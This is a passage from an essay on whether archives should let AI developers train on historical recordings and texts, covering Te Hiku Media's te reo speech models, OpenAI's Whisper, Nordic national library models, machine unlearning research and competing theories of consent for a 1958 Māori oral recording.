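The big internet companies' tools don't suit archives well either. In September 2026 Cloudflare, whose network handles more than a fifth of web domains, began blocking training crawlers by default for new customers, but only on pages with advertisements, which most archives don't have. An archive can choose to block training itself, but Cloudflare then also blocks crawlers that combine training with search. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare lists Google's and Bing's crawlers among these. The archive might keep its records out of models but disappear from search results, and a small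 public institution would lose more than it gained.

In February 2026 someone used New Zealand's Official Information Act to ask the museum Te Papa how it protected mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge) from scraping. Te Papa's *Official Information Act (OIA) Request* (2026) discloses that the museum had no risk assessment specific to scraping and had never made a budget request to counter AI-related risks to this knowledge. It was still only exploring Local Contexts notices. Software developers need a key to use the museum's data service, but everything available through it is also on the public website.

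Where Te Papa knows the origins of a taonga (treasure), its clearance process lets iwi support or oppose a proposed use or display. Four teams together spend up to the equivalent of 2.2 full-time jobs on this and related policies. In 2025, staff also drafted an analysis of data sovereignty in the museum's digital systems. But the clearance process only works on people who ask. An iwi may approve a photograph for the museum's website with visitors in mind, and a crawler can then copy it without clearance.

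### Where a label gets lost

Developers' usual methods suggest what would happen to Selmore's story if one of them collected it to train a speech model.

The labels are in the catalogue entry, both in the Library's standard record and in a machine-readable field. The sound is in separate files, one for each version of the recording. A crawler collecting speech saves a sound file and perhaps its web address, so it misses the labels unless someone has written them into the file itself. If another crawler collects the page for a text model, the wording of the labels may go into the training data, but only as another passage about Passamaquoddy culture. The model would learn from "This is not sold" without the developer's software treating it as an instruction.

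The developer then filters the recordings. Software that sorts speech by language may not have been trained on Passamaquoddy, and software that checks sound quality may reject a scratchy cylinder from 1890. Either could remove the story, which would protect it by accident. A developer who wants rare languages would adjust the filters to keep it. One who is careful about the law might check the copyright, find that it has expired, and see nothing wrong with using the story.

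The developer then cuts the recording into perhaps six 30-second clips and stores each with a transcript and a language code. If the developer removes duplicates, the copy it keeps may come from another website without labels. Once the clips are part of a larger dataset, the next company to download it has no reason to look for the catalogue.

Anderson and colleagues recommend putting a permanent Local Contexts identifier in the rights field of standard metadata. Keeping that identifier beside each clip would take a developer almost no work, and software could then leave out every labelled item automatically, but only if the developer chose to do so. American law restricts the removal of copyright information from works, but a community's label on a public-domain recording probably isn't covered. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes the labels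 as travelling with the data and restricting later use. They are supposed to work that way, but they usually don't once the data is in a training set.

### What a model remembers

A language model mostly learns patterns, but it also memorises some passages and can repeat them word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, until it reproduced hundreds of passages from its training data, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these passages came from a single document. Later work by Carlini and others found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times.

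How much a model memorises varies widely from one text to another. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, but little of most other books tested.

A general model will probably never reproduce word for word an archived letter that was scanned only once. It is more likely to reproduce a famous speech, or a whakapapa that several genealogy websites have copied. A small model fine-tuned on one family's recordings may pose the greatest risk, because it is trained on the same few hours again and again. A general model could still learn from a thousand archived letters how people in one district wrote to the government, without producing a single sentence that a descendant could identify.

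### Removing a record after training

Each adjustment to a model's weights during training builds on the ones before it, so the influence of a single archived letter is mixed with that of everything else in the training data. No list connects particular weights to particular documents.

The certain remedy is to delete the letter from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. According to Meta's documentation, training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours on graphics processors, which would cost more than US$60 million at two dollars an hour. No company will pay that each time a family objects. But an iwi that had fine-tuned a small speech recogniser on a few hundred hours of tape could probably repeat the job without one speaker's recordings at modest cost, so it could keep a promise to let speakers withdraw.

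Machine unlearning tries to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data, with less computation than retraining it without that data. Shi, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods in *MUSE*, using Harry Potter books and news articles as the material to forget. Most methods stopped the model repeating the text, but only one avoided leaving strong clues that the text had been in the training data. The methods often damaged the model's general ability. They also worked poorly when removal requests arrived one after another, as an archive's would.

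Compressing a model can restore knowledge it was trained to forget. Many people run models in a compressed form, with the weights rounded to fewer digits so that they fit on cheaper computers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models trained to forget while keeping their general ability retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83 per cent after compression. The training had changed the weights so little that rounding mostly erased the changes. A model could therefore pass a developer's test of forgetting and still regain much of the removed knowledge when compressed to run on a laptop.

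Leaving material out before training works better than trying to remove it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological weapons from the training data, and the models then resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject. The models showed no measurable loss of other abilities, though they could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt. The experiment removed a whole subject, however, and omitting a single book of minutes would achieve less if local histories that quote it stayed in the training data.

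It may also be possible to build models from which data can later be withdrawn. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* so that data owners can each train a separate module on their own machines and add it to a shared model. Switching off a module removes its data's contribution without more training. An iwi or a national archive could contribute a module and later withdraw it. But the developer has to choose this design at the start, and anyone who already has a copy of the module can keep running it.

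An objection can still have some effect after a model has been trained. The developer can delete the record from its stored datasets, leave it out of the next model, and filter the current model's answers to stop it quoting the record. Azin, Caudill and colleagues mention in *IKTRACE* (2026) that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it improperly. Deleting data from a repository protects against future training runs. Developers also replace their models often, so the record's influence fades from use. It may persist if the developer trains the new model on the old one's output, or if the old model's weights are public.

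An honest consent form would explain the limits of withdrawal. It could commit the archive to stop supplying a recording within a certain number of days and the developer to exclude it from later models, but it should also state that any model already trained on it will keep what it has learned. People may well refuse more often on these terms than if they were simply told they could withdraw at any time, and that would be a reason to use the honest wording.

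### Who governs the model

If a record can't be removed from a model, the people it came from might at least have a say over the model. Perry and colleagues argue that artists should have this say. They divide control into storage (who holds the files), circulation (the terms on which files move, including payment and the right to leave) and learning (who may train a model, and who governs the result). Artists' cooperatives already control storage and circulation. Their control generally stops at training, because consent to training doesn't settle who may later adapt, sell or switch off the model.

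The Choral Data Trust covers a dataset that the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded with 15 choirs in Britain for *The Call*, an exhibition with the Serpentine gallery in London. The trust appointed a data steward and developed its rules with lawyers, and outside partners could train models on the recordings. The choirs consented to this, and were far better informed than people whose work a crawler collects, but they don't decide who may adapt the models or what happens to them after the exhibition. Members of the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that grew out of a gallery that closed in 2023, vote every quarter on how to look after their shared archive and can withdraw their work from it, although they have no way to remove that work from a model.

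Perry and colleagues also criticise federated learning, a technique in which each participant's computer trains on its own data and sends back only changes to the weights. Because the data stays where it is, this appears to satisfy the principle that Māori data should stay in New Zealand, but the organiser usually keeps the finished model. The same problem arises when an archive lets a company train on minute books on a server in Wellington. If the contract covers only the scans, the company can comply fully and still take the model overseas.

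A contract could also limit who may run the model, bar the company from publishing the weights, require retraining at fixed intervals without any withdrawn records, and set a date after which nobody may use the model. These terms are realistic for a speech or handwriting model that depends on one collection. A company building a general model is unlikely to give one archive that much control, so in practice the archive can choose only whether to supply its records.

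The analogy with artists also fails on the question of who would govern. A choir's members can meet and vote, but the people named in a police file have never met and most may be dead, so an archive would first have to decide who represents them. Meetings also take time, and Perry and colleagues warn that unpaid stewardship falls to whoever can afford to do it. In a small hapū, that could mean one person who already has several other jobs.

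### Data commons

On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research organisation, held a meeting in New York on Indigenous data commons, which are shared arrangements through which communities set the terms for others' use of their language and cultural data. UNESCO published its conclusions in October. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) summarises them as a call for real decision-making power from the earliest stages of system design, not just more languages in models. According to The Living Library, an earlier GovLab webinar that included Maui Hudson, one of the people behind Local Contexts, presented commons as a "middle path" to control over data.

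Labels and licences leave each community to negotiate alone, whereas a commons could let communities negotiate together. A company would find it harder to ignore ten iwi with one set of terms and one lawyer than one iwi with a catalogue label. A commons could also offer things developers want, such as clean, well-described recordings that they can't get by crawling the web. That would give the communities bargaining power, as long as nobody has already put the recordings online.

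The GovLab (2026) received 180 applications from more than 50 countries for its incubator, a six-month programme of online training and mentoring with room for five or six Indigenous-led projects. AIthropology Lab points out that the initiative is not binding, and that a technology company, Microsoft, took part alongside the communities whose data companies want. Microsoft's involvement may be benign, since a commons needs customers who will accept its rules, but a community would be wise to pay for its own lawyer.

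A commons can also govern only what it holds. If a state archive keeps the original tapes and publishes its own digital copies, a developer can ignore the commons and use the archive's website. The Library of Congress avoided this by returning the Passamaquoddy recordings first and letting the tribe decide what the public would hear. An archive that put its tapes online years ago would have to take some of them down to join a commons.

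## What archives, companies and communities have done

Te Hiku Media avoids one weakness of a data commons because it holds the original recordings, builds the models and answers to the tribes whose speech it collects. Most other organisations that have trained models on archival material control only part of that process.

### How Te Hiku gathered its recordings

Five iwi of the far north, Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu, jointly own the station Te Hiku Media. From its start in 1990, staff interviewed elders who had grown up speaking te reo Māori, and taped community meetings and the openings of ancestral houses. The station's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) traces its move into technology to a May 2013 meeting at Mahimaru Marae, where elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions committing the station to passing on the living language in its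 far northern form.

By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of tape. Transcribing the interviews by hand was so slow that staff decided to teach a computer to do it. A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the correct text, so they asked the public to read sentences aloud on a website. The Northern Advocate, a regional newspaper, reported that the campaign drew 400 users and one hour of recordings in its first few days. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku estimated at the time that they needed about 200 hours. Mahelona and Jones (2020) report in *Indigenous ASR* that the team eventually collected more than 300 hours in ten days. The team also had 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

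The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku builds its models only from material that people contributed with full consent. People who read sentences aloud so that a computer can learn te reo have clearly agreed to training, but consent is less clear for the archive. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* mentions that some native speakers in the archive were born in the late nineteenth century, so they cannot have agreed to train a speech recogniser.

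"Full consent" for these recordings must therefore mean collective authority rather than individual consent. The speakers talked to a station that belonged to their own tribes and existed to keep the language alive, and elders from the same tribes later decided what the station should do next. This is still a much better basis for training than a state archive usually has, because the purpose and the people in charge hardly changed.

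### A better score and a delayed release

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate. Testers compare the software's transcript with a careful human one, count the words it got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words in the human transcript. A rate of 10 per cent means roughly one mistake in every ten words. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the software adds enough words that nobody spoke.

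*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's error rate for te reo fell from 27 to 10 per cent on a test set that Te Hiku's own staff compiled. Over the same period, the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the team replaced the model design, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra recordings alone.

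Te Hiku's language specialists listen to each recording, correct its transcript and decide whether it is suitable before it enters a dataset. They can leave out knowledge that isn't open to everyone, such as a restricted genealogy, which the automatic filters that web developers use would miss. This review takes time, and the team of 11 has little to spare.

The same specialists can delay a release. One version of the model tended to drop the second speaker in an interview, so the engineers joined clips of different people to train it on changes of speaker. The overall error rate fell, but the specialists noticed a new fault. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*, though the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one sometimes spelled the word as it sounded and split it, turning *whakamua*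 (forward) into *haka mua*, which means nothing.

The team held the model back because of a fault that they suspected came from 930 hours of added English, in which an "h" sound is nearly always written "h". They fixed the fault by adding about 90 hours of volunteers' recordings with plenty of regional variation, and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between the two languages. Another fault, in which the model confused the small words *ko* and *kua*, would not have stopped the release, because either word often made a grammatical sentence.

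Te Hiku rejected the faulty model, even though it had the lower error rate, because it misrepresented the people it was for. The five tribes had the power to reject it because their own station owned the model and employed people who could hear the mistake. Consent to the use of recordings wouldn't have given them that power.

Te Hiku's work also depended on public money. In 2019 the government awarded $13 million to its Papa Reo project, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. Most hapū that wanted to repeat this work would have neither that budget nor thirty years of their own tapes.

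### RNZ opens its archive

Te Hiku has also asked RNZ, the national radio broadcaster, for recordings, a rare example of a developer seeking permission from a state-funded collection. RNZ has more than 60 content-sharing agreements but had never before allowed access to its archive for building AI tools, according to its *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision, the national audiovisual archive, looks after the tapes.

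RNZ and Te Hiku signed an agreement in principle in December 2023. Ngā Taonga then consulted Māori through an online meeting and direct conversations with individuals and iwi, and the three organisations settled on four conditions. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings. RNZ supplies only unrestricted material that it has already broadcast. Te Hiku can't rebroadcast the recordings or reuse them in any way the parties haven't agreed to. There will be a review of whether the tools have become better at dialects and at transcribing names no longer in use. The first batch came from a collection already open to the public.

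Under Māori data sovereignty principles, consent should come before the deal, so the order of events is a weakness. Ngā Taonga did consult before the partners set the conditions, though. None of the four conditions gives a speaker's family the right to withdraw a recording, and limiting the supply to material already broadcast relies on an old decision to put someone on the radio. The third condition is the most useful for other archives because it covers everything Te Hiku might do with the tapes, including uses nobody foresaw, whereas most licences list what is forbidden and leave the rest open.

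RNZ also expects to benefit by using Te Hiku's service on its own recordings, and Ngā Taonga receives requests from families for transcripts of what their relatives said. *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (University of Auckland, 2024) describes a smaller arrangement made that year, in which the university's Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound planned to run sample recordings through Te Hiku's tool and compare the results with human transcripts. The archive's old chants and songs, in many dialects, are a hard test for software trained mostly on radio. Testing a tool on a recording need not train it, so a cautious archive could start with testing.

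Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, built an artificial voice that speaks te reo as people do in the Waikato and Maniapoto districts. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that Keegan chose not to release it publicly and was discussing its guardianship with three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, because the role should "sit with them" and not with the university. A Wellington company, Catalyst IT, donated a year of hosting and computing. Guardianship by the iwi would also depend on someone paying to keep the voice running.

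### Whisper and the 1,381 hours

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. OpenAI has not published the recordings, so outsiders cannot tell how many came from broadcasters or archives.

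Whisper learned Māori poorly. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the system, gives results in its appendices for FLEURS, a set of sentences that volunteers read aloud in about a hundred languages. The smallest Whisper model had a word error rate of 94.5 per cent for Māori, and the best had 38.5 per cent. The best model's rate for English was 4.2 per cent. Results for Māori were also erratic, with the medium-sized model making more mistakes than the small one.

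One reason may be that some of the 1,381 hours weren't in Māori. OpenAI used software to identify the language of each recording, and acknowledges in its paper that most of its supposed Welsh translation data was English that the software had mislabelled. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of Whisper on a recording of an older Chinese New Zealander who spoke mostly English, with some Cantonese, Taishanese and te reo. Six made a similar mistake, identifying the main language as Māori. If OpenAI's labelling software did the same, its Māori data would include a good deal of New Zealand English. OpenAI would then have taken less Māori speech than it seemed, though the other speakers were presumably not asked either.

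The strongest objections came from Te Hiku. In early 2023, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) asked in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* why the press covered artists' complaints about image generators but largely ignored a model trained on dozens of languages. Their main questions, quoted by Willison (2023) in *8th February 2023*, were where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to make something from it and release the result to everyone.

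Whether someone may access a recording, train a model on it, or release that model's weights are separate questions, and each could have a different answer. A radio station might put an interview online for its listeners without giving permission to build a model from it. Permission to build a model for research wouldn't cover giving away the weights. Many programmers admired OpenAI's decision to publish Whisper's weights, but publishing them openly also made the decision impossible to reverse.

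Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, accepted that generative AI could help revive Indigenous languages but objected to a non-Māori organisation releasing a speech model for te reo. He told Context that Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, and that it was "up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori". OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment.

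A user on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, started a discussion titled *Māori language governance & removal*. It proposed working with Māori on how their data may be used, and retraining and re-releasing Whisper without the language. The first person to reply pointed out that the request was on the page of an English-only version.

### Comparing the two

Te Hiku's 10 per cent and Whisper's 38.5 per cent come from different tests. Te Hiku's staff designed theirs around the speech their model needed to handle, while Whisper's test, FLEURS, consists of sentences read from a script. The gap is probably too wide for the difference in tests to explain fully. In the RNZ release, Jones said Te Hiku's tools recognised te reo better than the big technology companies' tools, with 92 per cent accuracy. Telkom University puts Te Hiku's accuracy at 82 per cent for speech that mixes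 Māori and English.

The figures don't show that asking permission produces a better model, because Te Hiku also had over three times as many hours of training data, much of it checked by fluent speakers. Permission may still have helped indirectly. People who trusted the station gave it 300 hours of speech that no crawler could have found, and the archive contains interviews with elders that a company could have obtained only by asking.

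Commercial models have also improved. *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*, a 2025 page by the speech company ElevenLabs, lists Māori among the languages where the company's software makes mistakes in 10 to 25 per cent of words. This is the vendor's own rating and covers a wide range, but the lower end is close to Te Hiku's result. If companies reach the same accuracy without asking anyone, communities will lose the practical argument for consent. The argument based on communities' authority would still apply, because it doesn't depend on accuracy.

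A model built without permission can also be useful to a community that has no alternative. Wong and colleagues, mostly members of the New Zealand Chinese Association, recorded interviews with five elders who spoke English and Cantonese. They estimated that transcribing the 12 hours and 42 minutes of interviews by hand would take 508 hours. Whisper took five hours, not counting corrections. Its best version got 12.1 per cent of words wrong on their test recording, and most of the difficulty was with the Chinese speech. Two versions, set to English, transcribed a Cantonese phrase meaning "go to hell" as "New Zealand". None could distinguish Cantonese from Taishanese.

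The five elders in that project were recorded for the same purpose but gave at least three different sets of conditions. All agreed to podcasts, teaching materials, documentaries and books. One wanted the recordings released only after death, while another wanted them fully open, with no need for anyone to ask again. The interviews will go to a public archive, and the speakers keep the rights. AI training isn't among the listed uses, so a developer who found the tapes there should approach the speakers, except perhaps the one who waived further requests.

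### National libraries that train their own models

National libraries in northern Europe have trained models on collections far larger than Te Hiku's, and under a different kind of authority. The law requires publishers to give the library a copy of what they issue, so it holds almost everything published there, though few of the people who appear in the collection chose to be included.

The National Library of Norway has been digitising its whole collection since 2006. In 2024 its AI laboratory released NB-Whisper, a version of OpenAI's Whisper model that it had fine-tuned on about 66,000 hours of Norwegian speech from parliamentary debates, subtitled broadcasts, audiobooks and an existing speech database. Fine-tuning cut the word error rate on the FLEURS benchmark from 10.4 to 6.6 per cent for Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian. The public could use the model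 free of charge. But because the library started from OpenAI's weights, NB-Whisper also relied on whatever OpenAI had collected from the web, including speech in Māori.

Norway has also measured how much copyrighted text affects a model's performance, which other countries have mostly debated. The government wanted evidence for a possible scheme to pay authors, and the library worked with universities to provide it. The researchers trained some large language models only on material that was free to use, and others also on books and newspapers that publishers controlled. They then tested all the models on the same range of tasks in Norwegian.

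Adding books and newspapers together tended to improve the results, while adding fiction seemed to make them worse. The researchers thought this could help in designing a payment scheme, though it would be odd to pay novelists nothing because fiction lowered a model's performance. The effect of a whole category of text is also a poor measure of any one author's contribution, which was far too small to detect.

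The library has since negotiated with rights holders' organisations over terms for using protected text. Norwegian authors and newspaper owners already had organisations that could bargain for them, so the state knew whom to negotiate with. The people those newspapers wrote about have no such body. Officials in Norway sought consent only from those who could demand payment, as is generally the case under copyright law.

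Some of the library's holdings are in Sámi languages. Its researchers have fine-tuned text-recognition software to read printed pages in four of them, using a moderate number of hand-corrected pages along with machine-transcribed and artificial ones. This helps Sámi readers search their own literature, which standard software reads badly. It is also a first step towards training language models, because it turns images they could hardly have used into clean text. The library should therefore agree conditions with a Sámi institution before running the software. The AI laboratory at the Sámi University of Applied Sciences, for which the Sámi Parliament sought funding in Geneva, could let Sámi researchers do more of this work themselves.

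Sweden's national library did something similar. Its data laboratory, KBLab, trained an early Swedish language model on newspapers, official reports and other text, and in 2025 released its own fine-tuned version of the Whisper speech recognition model. Most of the roughly 50,000 hours of training speech came from subtitled television and parliament, and a few dozen came from the state institute that collects dialect and folklore. Fine-tuning cut the error rate for Swedish on the FLEURS benchmark from 7.8 to 5.4 per cent.

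The dialect tapes are a tiny share of the training data, but they most resemble the recordings in other archives. The people on them talked to a folklorist about their village, and their recordings now help train a model to understand accents rarely heard on television. Most of them might have been pleased. The library did not need to ask them, because the EU's copyright exception for research covers heritage institutions.

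Both libraries publish their models, though they can't publish much of the training data. A Swede may have to visit a reading room to see a newspaper from 1995, but anyone in the world can download a model trained on it. This hardly matters for an ordinary news story, since the model won't reproduce it. It matters more as a precedent, because an archive could use the same reasoning to release a model trained on closed files, and access restrictions were never written with that in mind.

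### Open datasets

Other projects publish the text itself. In June 2025 the Institutional Data Initiative, a group based at Harvard Law School's library, released Institutional Books, which contains the text of 983,004 volumes from Harvard's collections. The dataset has about 242 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) and covers more than 250 languages. Google had scanned the books in a project that began in 2006. Microsoft and OpenAI have funded the group.

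The team started with more than a million scanned volumes and kept those that a shared database of library rights decisions marked as public domain. Common Corpus, which the French company Pleias coordinates, is several times larger, at around two trillion tokens. Any text that is out of copyright or has a permissive licence qualifies. Old books and newspapers from libraries make up the largest part, and the rest includes government documents, scientific papers and computer code.

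These projects choose text far more carefully than a general crawl does. A developer can see where each text came from, and each is either free of copyright, used with the owner's permission, or used in a way the owner has no right to refuse. Common Corpus also shows that developers can gather enough text to train a model without using pirated books. Its makers corrected bad scans, removed personal details, and trained a classifier to find racist and other abusive passages, which are common in old newspapers.

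None of those steps depends on whether a community agreed. A missionary's dictionary, or an ethnographer's collection of songs that the singers considered restricted, passes a copyright check as easily as a railway timetable does. An abuse filter might delete a settler's insults but leave the restricted songs beside them. A project that already records the source of every text could, with little extra work, also check a list of works that communities had asked it to leave out.

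These collections are too large for individual consultation, which would mean tracing the descendants of everyone mentioned in a million books. Most of the authors also wanted readers. The case for consultation is strongest for the small part of the collections in which an outsider wrote down what other people knew. Librarians could find much of this material through the catalogue, since subject headings for folklore and Indigenous languages already exist.

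### Recording new speech

Some researchers record new speech for training data instead of using archived tapes. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project between Google, the University of Western Australia and the Australian National University. Most Indigenous people in Australia speak Aboriginal English, which has its own pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary, and speech software handles it poorly. Much of the earlier research on Indigenous languages focused on ancestral ones. The team argues that people also need tools for the language they actually use, for example when they deal with public services.

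The researchers collect speech through yarning, a cultural form of group storytelling, rather than formal interviews. One reason they give is that many Indigenous Australians find direct questions awkward or offensive, and some will say "yes" to a non-Indigenous person without fully understanding the question. Linguists call such agreement gratuitous concurrence, and it is a serious problem for obtaining consent.

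When a stranger from a university or a company reads out the direct questions on a consent form, people may sign out of politeness rather than agreement. In older archives, a researcher's note that an informant "agreed" could record the same politeness. Glenys Collard, a Nyungar researcher who co-wrote the paper, has led earlier work in which Aboriginal people helped to choose where recording took place, who took part and how. People who have shaped a project in this way understand it well enough to give meaningful consent.

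Hutchinson and colleagues admit that this doesn't remove the difference in power. Indigenous people are less likely to start such projects or control their budgets, and company-run projects can include participation just for appearances. They treat the ethical use of language data as a minimum, and ask who will control the project's outputs and whether relationships will outlast it. Those questions are pressing because Google is involved. A speaker may trust Collard completely but have no opinion on, or influence over, how future versions of Google's software use the result.

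Tribes in the United States can forbid data collection on their reservations. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American engineer who founded the group Indigenous in AI, told Context that this authority ends at the reservation's border, so collectors can work around it, and that many communities refuse to work with a handful of large corporations. He suggested a cooperative that would pay communities for their data. That arrangement suits new recordings, because nobody else has a copy yet. New recordings can't replace the voices of elders who have died, so Te Hiku's archive matters more than the sentences its volunteers recorded to anyone who wants to know how te reo sounded a century ago.

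### What the results can be compared on

None of these projects compared a model trained on material that people had agreed to share with an otherwise identical model trained on material used without asking. A fair comparison would need the same number of hours of recordings in the same language, the same model design, and a test that neither side had written. Even then the two sets of recordings would differ, because people who are asked leave things out. Norway's experiment comes closest, but it measured the value of adding protected text and didn't compare text from willing and unwilling authors.

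Successful projects are the easiest to study. If an iwi refuses a company and the company goes away, there is no model to test and usually no announcement. The drawbacks of refusal are therefore hard to see, and so are its benefits, because nobody can measure the accuracy of a genealogy that stayed private.

The table shows whose agreement each project sought, as far as is publicly known. Word error rates from different tests are not directly comparable.

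| Case | Material | Permission sought | Permission not sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's speech recogniser | Volunteers' sentences and the station's own archive | Volunteers; elders of the five iwi, on the station's direction | Speakers who died before the project began | 10% word error rate for te reo on its own test |
| RNZ's recordings for Te Hiku | Māori-language radio already broadcast | RNZ and Ngā Taonga; iwi and individuals consulted | Probably many speakers' families | Four conditions; better handling of dialects and old names is the aim |
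| Whisper | 680,000 hours of web audio | None known | Speakers and their communities | 38.5% word error rate for te reo on FLEURS |
| Norway's library models | Broadcasts, parliament, audiobooks, books and newspapers | Rights holders' organisations, for later use of protected text | People heard or described | 6.6% word error rate for Bokmål on FLEURS; evidence on the value of protected text |
| Sweden's library models | Subtitled television, parliament and some dialect tapes | The institutions that supplied material | People heard or described | 5.4% word error rate for Swedish on FLEURS |
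| Institutional Books | 983,004 public-domain volumes | Harvard's library | Communities described in the books | 242 billion tokens, free to download |
| Common Corpus | Public-domain and openly licensed text | Owners, through their licences | Communities described in the texts | About two trillion tokens with known sources |
| Aboriginal English project | New recordings | Speakers, with an Aboriginal researcher on the team | None known | Work under way in 2025 |

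## Which consent ought to decide

Suppose that in 1958 a producer for New Zealand's state radio recorded a woman of 81 at her home. She spoke in te reo Māori about a flood, planting kūmara (sweet potato) and the loss of a block of her hapū's land. She also named her great-grandparents and complained about a cousin who drank. She died in 1961. The tape is now in a public archive, where anyone may listen to it, and its copyright has expired. About 200 of her descendants are alive, some near her old home and others in Auckland or Sydney.

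The archive receives two requests. An AI company wants this tape and 3,000 like it to train a general model, which it will sell. An iwi radio station wants them for a speech recogniser that it will run itself. Under current New Zealand law, the archive could probably agree to both without asking the family or the hapū. Under the principles of Māori data sovereignty, it would need the agreement of the speaker's people for either. The law doesn't settle which approach to consent would be right.

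### An elected government

One view is that the public owns public records, so a government that the public elects may decide how people use them. The state paid for the tape and has kept it for everyone. The decision affects the descendants, taxpayers, learners of te reo and anyone who might one day use it to speak to a health line, and all the adults among them can vote. Any smaller group would be deciding for people who had no part in choosing it. Voters can remove a minister who sells the nation's tapes too cheaply, but they can't remove an elder or an archivist. This view doesn't favour the company, since a government could refuse both requests or charge for one of them.

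The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives this view some support in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001). She doubted that individuals could grasp everything that might happen to their data in a large genetic database, and suggested splitting consent into two stages. The public would first agree to a system for collecting and using data, and individuals would then give a more limited consent to particular uses.

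Iceland tried something like this in 1998, when its parliament approved a national database of health records that people could opt out of. O'Neill mentions that critics objected to how Iceland conducted the public stage. In 2003, despite parliament's vote, the country's Supreme Court ruled that a woman could keep her dead father's records out of the database, because they might reveal something about her.

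The state can own a tape without having authority over everything on it, just as a public hospital can own its files without owning the private information in them. Majority rule also works badly here. Te Tiriti was an agreement between two parties, and Māori are now fewer than one in five New Zealanders, so the other party can always outvote them. Earlier governments ran schools that punished children for speaking te reo, which is partly why recordings like this one are so valuable.

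Defenders can answer that Māori vote too, that Parliament reserves seats for Māori voters, and that somebody has to settle disputes that hapū can't settle among themselves. Those are good reasons for Parliament to decide who has authority over the tape, but poor reasons to assume that it has already given that authority to the archive. The decision to open the tape was about listeners, not AI training. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) draws the same distinction for material on the web: "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended".

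The little evidence there is suggests that most people don't regard availability as permission, which matters if the public is to decide. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public whether companies should be allowed to train on publicly available data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90 per cent were against and 4 per cent in favour, compared with 64 per cent against and 31 per cent in favour among practitioners.

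The sample is weak. Loakman and Lin recruited people in 2025 through university email lists, social media and a website where people swap surveys. Most respondents were European, and the survey was only in English. Of the public respondents, 83 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, so some may have been objecting to AI companies in general. The tape also has no copyright holder, and the survey didn't ask about descendants. The difference between the two groups still deserves attention, because practitioners choose the training data, and their pay and careers may depend on having plenty of it.

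Loakman and Lin also summarise a larger American survey by the Pew Research Center, which covered more than 5,000 adults and more than 1,000 people who had written AI papers in 2024. The experts were much more hopeful than the general public about what AI would do for medicine, education and the economy. That helps to explain why practitioners are readier to allow training, but hope about AI isn't the same as a view about consent.

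Any question about "public data" leaves out much of what people care about. Martin and Nissenbaum, in *Privacy of Public Data*, challenge the usual division between private information, which the law protects strongly, and public information, which it protects much less. In two large studies, they had people judge short descriptions of information passing from one party to another. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, reports that people considered who sent the information, who received it, whom it was about, what kind it was and on what terms it was passed on. When a description left out some of these details, people made different assumptions about them. A useful survey about the tape would therefore need to say who wanted it and what the speaker had expected.

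### Nobody left to ask

On another view, only individuals can consent, because consent gives people control over what others do to them, and a hapū has no single mind that could understand a proposal and agree to it. The speaker could have consented, but she is dead, so the archive should instead weigh the benefits and harms to the living.

On this view the archive can easily grant the station's request. It could probably grant the company's too, if it first removed the remark about the cousin, whose children may be alive. It should refuse a company that wanted to imitate the speaker's voice, because her grandchildren might hear that voice in an advertisement. The archive would count their distress as a harm without giving them a veto.

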